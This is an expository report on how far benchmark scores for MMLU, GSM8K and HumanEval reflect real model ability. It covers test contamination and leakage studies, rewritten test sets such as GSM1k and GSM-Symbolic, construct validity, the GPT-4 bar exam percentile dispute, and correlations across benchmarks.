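Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let the models keep writing after the answer. A base model will naturally continue with more questions in the same format. Some models produced the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of these had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original typing error, "examble".

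The team counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the official answer, which for HumanEval was the complete reference solution.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | under 0.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 6.9% |

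These percentages are minimums, because a model may have memorized a question without reproducing it. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval, but only 6.1% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because HumanEval+ uses rewritten reference solutions that no longer match the old ones.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 100% to 3.66% on HumanEval and from 91.21% to 17.21% on GSM8K. The new scores are low because few questions had not leaked, so they are not estimates of ERNIE's ability. Only 19.9% of GSM8K had not leaked, which made 19.9% the highest possible score. ERNIE got about 86% of those remaining problems right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the remaining problems were new to it, then seeing the others in advance raised its overall score by only about five points. But it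 may have seen the remaining problems too, in which case its true ability could be much lower. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all six problems that had not leaked, but that is too few to be informative.

Newer tests have a similar problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models practical computing tasks and marks their work with hidden tests. When Qin and colleagues ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 of the tasks, its output on nine of them included marking rules it had never been given. The earlier Kimi K3's output did so on one.

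### Writing a new GSM8K

The most direct check is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones, because a model that relied on memory will do worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

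The comparison only works if the two tests are equally difficult, so the team tried to match them. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team dropped any where the answers differed. It then removed more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models.

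When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, whose training data predate GSM8K, also did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Luck would rarely produce a gap of more than four points on tests of this size. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family did worse on the new problems. But these models were not just reciting answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a version of Llama 2 with 25 times the parameters.

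The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the developers might have kept the test out of their training data, or that the models might have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the test no longer mattered. They leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had kept the test out of the training data for only its largest model.

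The team also tested whether memorization caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was only part of the cause. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or tried several versions of a model and released the one with the best GSM8K score.

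MMLU has had no equally careful replacement. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduced a similar test that draws questions from a wider range of sources and alters them by three rules to prevent accidental contamination. Its makers published practice questions but kept the test questions private, though private tests seem to saturate much as public ones do. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Some of the 14.6-point gap may be due to contamination, but the makers also describe their test as challenging. Without evidence that people find both tests equally hard, such as Zhang and colleagues had for theirs, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from harder questions.

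### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that understands a problem should solve it just as well with different numbers.

They also made a version called GSM-NoOp by adding a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

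| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and instead imitated solutions from their training data. This conclusion became well known, and the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that the paper is still commonly cited. But GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, so it can't have depended on remembering the original answers. Its much larger loss on GSM-NoOp must have another cause. A model that has practised on school problems may have learned to assume, as a pupil might, that every number in a problem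 is needed to solve it.

Statisticians would also question the smaller drops. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original problems as exact. With 100 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of four points. Mirzadeh and colleagues stand by their method but acknowledge that the results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

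They had also taken the variation in scores between the 50 sets of new problems as a sign of weak reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. Luck alone could produce that much variation. A flawless reasoner would score 100% on every set, but Gemma averaged 79.1%. If a model has a 79.1% chance of solving any problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The standard deviation of Gemma's scores was 3.0 points.

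Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original open models. They allowed for some problems being harder than others and for the 50 versions of a problem being closely related, and found that performance changed significantly for only eight models. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. After they corrected for this, the change remained significant for only four of the eight.

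A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. In the original table, 22 of the 25 models did better on the old problems than on the new ones, which would be unlikely if the two sets were equally hard for them. Larger numbers in the new problems or contamination could each explain some of this pattern. Długosz and colleagues also tried different prompts and found just two models whose drop they could explain only by reliance on patterns from the training data.

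All 20 of those models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. *GSM-SEM* (2026) covers larger and more recent ones, with GSM8K problems rewritten so that their meaning changes. It reports results at six settings of a filter on the new problems:

| Model | Drop with no filter | Drop with the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 12.2% |
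| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 4.8% | 13.5% |

With no filter, the drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 14 models, though not for Grok 3. Changing the problems can therefore lower the scores of larger models too. The big drops under the strictest filter are harder to interpret, because problems that differ more from the originals may also be more difficult.

### Practice without the test questions

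A developer can raise a score considerably without using any test questions. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million problems modelled on GSM8K's training problems, about 1,600 for each one. The solutions were Python programs, so a computer did the arithmetic. Training on these problems and solutions raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. With a verifier of the same size choosing among 48 attempts, the model reached 81.5%, higher than GPT-3.5's own 77.4%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had scored 56.8%.

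Liu and colleagues searched their problems for copies of the test and found that only 22 of 11 million unique questions shared a run of 13 words with it. GPT-3.5 might have produced some paraphrases that this search missed. But the small model also scored 75.6% on SVAMP, a different set of arithmetic problems, without further training, so its skill at arithmetic word problems extended beyond the original test. Its score does not show that it was better at reasoning in general than a model more than 50 times its size.

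Many developers have given their models practice of this kind, often less deliberately. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to their training text. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

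The team then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups disappeared. This suggests that the newer models' advantage had come mainly from earlier training on similar questions, not from better ways of learning from ordinary text.

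Memorized test questions are a less likely explanation. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the testers compared the probabilities of complete answers. When the testers put the same questions into MMLU's format, with a letter for each option, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorizing the questions should have given them an advantage in both formats. They seem to have got better at answering with a letter.

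Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of practice as cheating. For GSM8K, it is hard to separate practice for the test from learning the subject, because someone who works through 600,000 mathematics problems learns some mathematics. The distinction is clearer for MMLU, where practice at choosing answer letters raises a model's score without teaching it much virology or law.

### How much of the rise can contamination explain?

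For a weak model, contamination could explain almost all of a high score. Llama 2 went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K after training only on paraphrases of the test questions, so a surprisingly good result from a small model with undisclosed training data is weak evidence of ability. Researchers have measured much smaller effects in models that people used. The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points. Practice on similar tasks, which accounted for about 19 points on GSM8K, seems to have mattered more than leaked questions.

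For leading models, contamination can explain only a small part of the rise on GSM8K. The best score went from 55% in 2021 to more than 95% in 2024. If leaked answers had caused most of that increase, the models would have done far worse on GSM1k and on problems with new numbers, but they lost at most a few points. Leading models can now also do much harder work that had no published answers, such as turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form, so they are unlikely to need leaked answers to solve GSM8K problems. Aristo showed that success at harder questions doesn't guarantee success at easy ones, but GSM1k tested the easy skill directly.

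The evidence on MMLU is less clear. GPT-4o scored about 44 points higher than GPT-3 had in 2020. Even if contamination caused GPT-4o's entire 14.6-point drop on MMLU-CF, it would explain only a third of that increase. HumanEval is the most exposed of the three, since its solutions are on GitHub and two of the four base models that Qin and colleagues tested could write out most of them. But the best models now fix problems in real software projects, so they could very probably write HumanEval's short functions without having seen the solutions.

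Contamination matters more when people use these scores to rank the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 were 0.4 points apart on GSM8K, so a handful of leaked problems could reverse their order.

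## What does a high score show about a model's abilities?

A score of 90% on MMLU, GSM8K or HumanEval shows that a model gave accepted answers to about nine questions in ten under one particular protocol. People often go further and conclude that the model has expert knowledge, can reason or can program. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The questions are a fair sample of the ability.
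2. A model needs the ability to answer them correctly.
3. A high score goes with the same other skills in a model as in a person.
4. The average is a fair summary of the separate results.

GSM8K does best against this list if the claim is only about school arithmetic. MMLU does worst, mainly because people make much broader claims about it. For all three tests, the comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. The scores are more useful for predicting how a model will do on other tests.

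### Are the questions a fair sample?

Benchmark makers often don't choose their questions systematically. *Measuring what Matters* searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts picked out the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

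| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what its benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Took questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compared models with a human score | 32.4% |
| Used statistics to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

These figures are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers only conference papers, so it can miss benchmarks that companies publish themselves, as OpenAI did with GSM8K and HumanEval.

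A common shortcut is to use whatever questions are easy to get. About 12% of the papers did only this, and another 27% did it in part. MMLU's makers did this too, collecting free questions from the internet. They had no list of everything an expert should know, so they could not check whether their questions were a fair sample of that knowledge.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds some rather arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The choice of tasks in a benchmark can be arbitrary too. GLUE's makers, for example, chose its tasks from 30 suggestions by colleagues, partly on practical grounds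 such as licensing and file formats. Raji and colleagues wrote about GLUE and the image-recognition test ImageNet, but MMLU has the same problem.

A test doesn't have to cover everything to be informative. A pollster can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, because the pollster knows who the voters are and can pick them at random. Test writers can't sample general intelligence this way, because nobody has a list of everything it covers. The argument is therefore strong against claims about general ability and much weaker against claims about narrow abilities. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, clearly limited tasks.

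OpenAI told GSM8K's writers what kind of problem it wanted and how many steps each should take, and *Measuring what Matters* calls the result "a generally valid benchmark" for grade-school mathematics. The paper calls for more clarity when people draw conclusions about logical reasoning from mathematics problems. A high score also doesn't show how a model would handle larger numbers, because the writers kept the numbers easy enough for mental calculation. The paper makes the same point about AIME, a contest that bans calculators.

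HumanEval is a small but reasonable sample of short, clearly described Python functions. Its makers acknowledged that it leaves out most of what programmers do.

### Does a correct answer require the ability?

A model can get an MMLU question right by ruling out options, guessing or having seen the question before. Lucky guesses are unlikely on GSM8K because the model has to produce a number. They are least likely on HumanEval because the model has to write a program, although some incorrect programs pass its tests.

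A correct answer may also require several abilities at once. *Measuring what Matters* uses GSM8K as an example and notes that the problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning as well as arithmetic. It suggests rating each problem by how much of each skill it requires. It also suggests letting models answer with an expression, such as (48 − 30) ÷ 2 for the baker's rolls, and having software calculate the result, so that a model that understood the problem isn't marked wrong for a division error.

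A high GSM8K score is easier to interpret than a low one. A model that solves nearly all the problems without having memorized them must be able to read, reason and calculate at the level they require. A low score could mean that the model lacks one of these abilities, or that it gives its answers in a form the scoring software can't read.

A high MMLU score supports some claims about a model better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know what models had learned from their training text, and for that purpose the test should reward remembered facts. In a person, remembering many such facts is also a sign of years of study and practice, but a model may have the facts without the abilities that people develop along the way.

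Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a broader objection in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argue that human benchmarks are meaningless for language models because models solve problems differently from people, and that professional exams don't resemble professional work anyway. But a different method isn't necessarily worse. A calculator doesn't multiply the way a pupil does, and people trust it more. The difference matters when a method works on the test questions but fails on others that a person would find just as easy, as happened when Mirzadeh and colleagues added the five small kiwis to a GSM8K problem.

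### Does a score mean the same in a model as in a person?

Exam boards know roughly what a high mark indicates about a person. Sühr and colleagues argue that this knowledge doesn't carry over to machines. They compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 wouldn't mean it was dead.

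Test designers often describe the relationship between an ability and a test item with an equation:

score on the item = baseline + loading × ability + noise

The baseline reflects how easy the item is, and the loading is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Designers estimate both from many people's answers. The test works equally well for a new group only if it has measurement invariance, which means that members of the new group have the same chance of answering each item correctly as anyone else with the same ability. Without it, two test-takers can have the same score but different abilities.

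Some results look unlike anything a person would produce. Aristo failed to count a few objects, and GPT-3 scored higher in College Medicine than in Elementary Mathematics.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, checked whether a large set of models shows the same pattern as people. They took the models' scores on GSM8K, parts of MMLU and two other tests from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and sorted them into 12 measures of four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing.

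The four abilities did not appear as expected. A statistical model that included them gave negative values for some quantities that can't be negative. Ilić and Gignac did find a strong general factor, which affected all 12 measures, and a weaker one that combined specialist knowledge with reading. They had classed GSM8K and HellaSwag as reasoning tests, but GSM8K's correlation with HellaSwag was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for a set of mathematics questions from MMLU. No people took the tests for this study, so it doesn't directly compare people with language models. The researchers may also have misclassified some tests.

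Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which tests of sexism, racism and morality, taken from research on people, failed to predict how models behaved in practical tasks.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for machines and validate them on machines, but it is difficult to decide which machines to use. An exam board can calibrate a test on a sample of school-leavers, but many of the roughly 4,500 models listed on Hugging Face's leaderboard were altered versions of the same few. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing those that seemed too similar. It is also unclear whether one model should count as a single test-taker or as a whole population, since its answers can change with the prompt.

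For GSM8K and HumanEval, the question hardly arises, because there is so little data on people to carry over.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a model's exam result concerns the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where that figure came from.

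Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298.

The organization that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam said in a footnote to a draft paper that a chart from a recent sitting would place it near the 90th percentile. Martínez found that a score of 300 was at that level on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The typical candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July. On the latest July chart, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile.

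Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time test takers, using official averages and assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Finally, he excluded everyone who failed, so that the comparison was only with people who could become lawyers.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
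| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(For the whole exam among candidates who passed, the paper's abstract gives about the 48th percentile instead of the 45th.)

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 scored 297, one point below OpenAI's figure, and that even Arizona's high pass mark is 273.

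A score of 298 can put a model near the top 10% or slightly below the middle, depending on the comparison group. To judge whether GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer, the right comparison is with people who passed. Even then, the comparison is only useful if the exam measures what lawyers do, and Martínez gives reasons to doubt this for people as well as machines. The exam covers general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't spend their time answering multiple-choice questions. He also argues that a model trained on so much text is in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

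MMLU's law questions resemble those in the bar exam, and all of them are multiple choice. They therefore test the kind of task on which GPT-4 compared best with people and leave out the written work, on which it compared worst. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that the essays are closer to what lawyers do every day. GPT-4's written score is less certain, though, because he reproduced its multiple-choice score but found several problems with how the essays had been graded.

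GPT-4's other exam results also make it hard to interpret its bar exam score as one would a person's. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature, and few people who write essays good enough to pass a bar exam would do so badly on it.

A bar exam also doesn't reveal mistakes that human candidates rarely make. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge punished for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but people interpreting their exam marks still have to ask who the comparison group was and what the exam left out.

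### What does the average summarize?

MMLU's average gives more weight to subjects with more questions. Sühr and colleagues point out that the test has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model scores ten percentage points higher than another in law, 35 points lower in chemistry, and the same in everything else. It answers about 176 more law questions correctly and about 106 fewer chemistry questions, so its average is about half a point higher.

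Testers can also average the scores for the 57 subjects, so that each subject counts equally. Three of these subjects are in law and two are in chemistry. This method puts the same model 0.7 points behind. There is no general reason to prefer either method. A law firm would want the law scores, and a chemist the chemistry scores.

Such lopsided models have been less common than this example might suggest. Ilić and Gignac combined some of MMLU's subjects into three groups: law, ethics and philosophy; health; and miscellaneous knowledge. Across their 591 models, scores on these groups correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. A model that scored higher than others on health nearly always scored higher on law too, so one average summarized all three groups well. Scores on a set of elementary mathematics questions correlated much less strongly with the three groups, at 0.55 to 0.59. Part of that difference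 may be due to chance, since the set had only 41 questions.

GSM8K's average is easier to interpret because the problems are similar, although a model that misses 10% of them may miss mostly the longer ones. A model can score 90% on HumanEval by solving nine in ten problems every time and never solving the rest, or by having a 90% chance of solving each problem. The second kind of model is more useful to a programmer who can run the code and try again.

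### Scores on different tests rise together

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, just as models that do well on one MMLU subject tend to do well on the rest. This is the best evidence that the scores reflect something broader than the ability to answer those particular questions.

Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how strongly scores on different tests are correlated. This method finds the weighted average of the test scores that varies most from model to model, then calculates the share of the total variation that this average accounts for. With five unrelated tests, the share would be 20%, the same as each test contributes. If every pair of the five had a correlation of 0.71, the share would be (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or about 77%.

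*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and five other tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used the same three tests plus MATH and GPQA Diamond. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) included MMLU and GSM8K among 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered ten widely used benchmarks.

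| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to one common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | about 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models, tests and statistical methods. All are higher than the 40% to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for people taking intelligence tests. They suggest this is partly because benchmarks have so many questions, which makes scores more reliable, and partly because benchmarks are less varied than intelligence tests. None of the benchmarks they used involved spatial reasoning, for example.

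Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which also produces correlations between largely unrelated abilities. Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each model's score with the one the trend predicted for its release date. The common factor then accounted for 77% of the variation instead of 90%. Models that scored above the trend on one test still tended to do so on the others.

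Krakauer also thinks models are becoming more specialized. On four tests, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to show a trend, as he acknowledges. Saturation could also lower that share, because differences due to chance and protocol don't carry over from one test to another.

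### Why a correlation doesn't show what a test measures

Among children aged 6 to 12, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, but it can help someone who knows nothing else about a child guess how well the child reads. It no longer helps if all the children are the same age.

Training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) could affect language models' scores the way age affects people's. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the common factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Sühr and colleagues therefore warn against treating correlations between benchmarks as evidence of intelligence. They imagine a new test called IntelliBench, whose makers claim it measures intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the claims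 about those other benchmarks are wrong, the correlation counts against IntelliBench.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* sets out a stricter standard. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. GSM8K scores should therefore correlate more strongly with MATH scores than with HumanEval scores.

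Krakauer's results show the opposite. After he allowed for release dates, scores on GSM8K and HumanEval had the strongest correlation of any pair of tests, at 0.90. He suggests that both tests depend on carrying out a procedure step by step, while MATH and GPQA Diamond depend on harder reasoning. It may simply be that GSM8K and HumanEval are both fairly easy, so models reached top scores on them at about the same time. His sample of nineteen models is too small to decide between these explanations.

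He also subtracted the common factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five tests contributed almost equally to the common factor, so after the subtraction a model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If one is above average, the others must be below average on balance. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what he found.

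Ren and colleagues, who include MMLU's lead author Dan Hendrycks, checked whether tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its users want, measure anything separate from general capability. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability, higher than the average of 0.68 between pairs of ordinary capability tests. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice that Ren and colleagues warn against and call "safetywashing".

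MT-Bench scores correlate highly with capability, but this doesn't prove that the test measures only capability, since more capable models may really be better at doing what users want. Still, a higher score on a test with such a high correlation is weak evidence of any safety improvement beyond what comes with greater capability.

### What the scores can predict

Ruan and colleagues tested how well simple benchmarks predict performance on more complicated work. They used models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and four other tests to predict their results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of tasks in which a model has to take many actions in a row. They fitted their formula to weaker models and left out the strongest. The formula accurately predicted the AgentBench scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and GPT-4's score on AgentBoard. These scores were more than ten points higher than any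 used to fit the formula.

HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions. Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability drives success on such tasks. The weights alone can't establish that, because HumanEval scores might only reflect something else that helps. The predictions could also have been partly lucky, since only one or two models were left out each time.

Formulas published in May 2024 predicted how future models would do on tasks such as subtracting three-digit numbers and unscrambling words. When checked that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, the formulas still worked well. Formulas that only described the older models would probably have failed.

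Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU, into a single capability number for each of 179 models. They assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's capability equals a test's difficulty. The scale's reference point is WinoGrande, a test of filling in a missing word, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, has a predicted score of 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5, at 2.65, has 93%. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, they would score 38% and 63%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of about 10 points on the easy test and about 26 on the harder one. For the same reason, a small gap near the top of MMLU or GSM8K may reflect a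 large difference in ability.

Ho and colleagues then compared their capability numbers with time horizons from METR, an organization that evaluates models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Their formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. On models they had left out of the calculation, the capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-Bench Verified, which is much more like real programming than HumanEval is, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all.

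This is fairly direct evidence that benchmark scores, taken together, correlate with the ability to complete longer tasks. But time horizons and capability numbers have both risen quickly, so some of the correlation arises because newer models are better at both. METR's tasks also have clear goals and success criteria, which many jobs lack.

User votes are another rough guide to usefulness. On Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and choose the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the site's ratings and general capability. Benchmark scores would therefore have helped somewhat to predict which model people preferred, with many exceptions. A voter also judges a single conversation and may not notice a mistake that causes trouble later.

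Predictions from test scores are least reliable for models with unusual training. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-Bench Verified and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. The small model in TinyGSM is a more extreme case, since it beat GPT-3.5 on GSM8K but nobody would expect it to match GPT-3.5 in law or medicine.

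### Which readings of a 90% score are justified?

| Claim about a model that scores 90% | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| It would do about as well on new questions of the same kind | Yes for leading models on GSM8K; less certain for MMLU and HumanEval |
| It would probably beat a model that scores 60% on other tests of knowledge, mathematics or code | Yes, unless one of them had special training |
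| It has the abilities of a person who scores 90% | No |
| It can do the work of a doctor, a lawyer or a programmer | No, not from this score alone |

The claim about new questions is safest for GSM8K because of the leading models' results on GSM1k. Rankings usually carry over to new questions better than scores do. Sühr and colleagues describe a study in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks from scratch. The models kept their order, but their accuracy changed a good deal. However, the order is only reliable when the models have learned from the same data, and competing language models usually haven't.

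The claim about professional work could still be true of a particular model, but supporting it requires evidence from the work itself and a decision about how many mistakes are acceptable. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80% accuracy might be enough to tell species of iris apart, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99%.

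## Why are the three still used when better tests exist?

Many people still run MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval in 2026 for purposes that don't require separating the best models. Researchers use them because they cost little to run, small models can attempt them, and a falling score is a sign that a change has damaged a model. Reviewers also expect these tests out of habit, and little-known companies can use them to advertise.

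### Cost

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The table gives rough costs for one run of each test, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. For comparison, it includes an imaginary agent test of 500 software tasks. In each task the model takes 40 actions, and for each action it rereads an average of 20,000 tokens and writes 300.

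| Test | Assumed tokens per item | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 150 read, 200 written | $0.20 |
| GSM8K, without solved examples | 100 read, 250 written | $1.80 |
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 800 read, 1 written | $11 |
| Agent test | 800,000 read, 12,000 written | $430 |

On these assumptions, a single agent task costs $0.86, about four times as much as running all of HumanEval. Real bills vary a lot because some models write thousands of tokens before choosing a multiple-choice answer, and many companies charge less for text that a model rereads. An agent test also needs a separate sandbox with the right software for each task, while EleutherAI's harness runs MMLU or GSM8K with one command.

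Low cost is a good reason for a student to choose MMLU over an agent test, but it doesn't explain choosing MMLU over MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has fewer questions, software can mark it just as easily, and Hugging Face ran both tests with the same harness.

### Comparison with older models

A developer who reports MMLU can compare a new model with almost every important model since GPT-3 without testing the older ones. DeepMind never released Gopher, for example, so outsiders can compare a new model with it only on tests that DeepMind ran in 2021, including MMLU.

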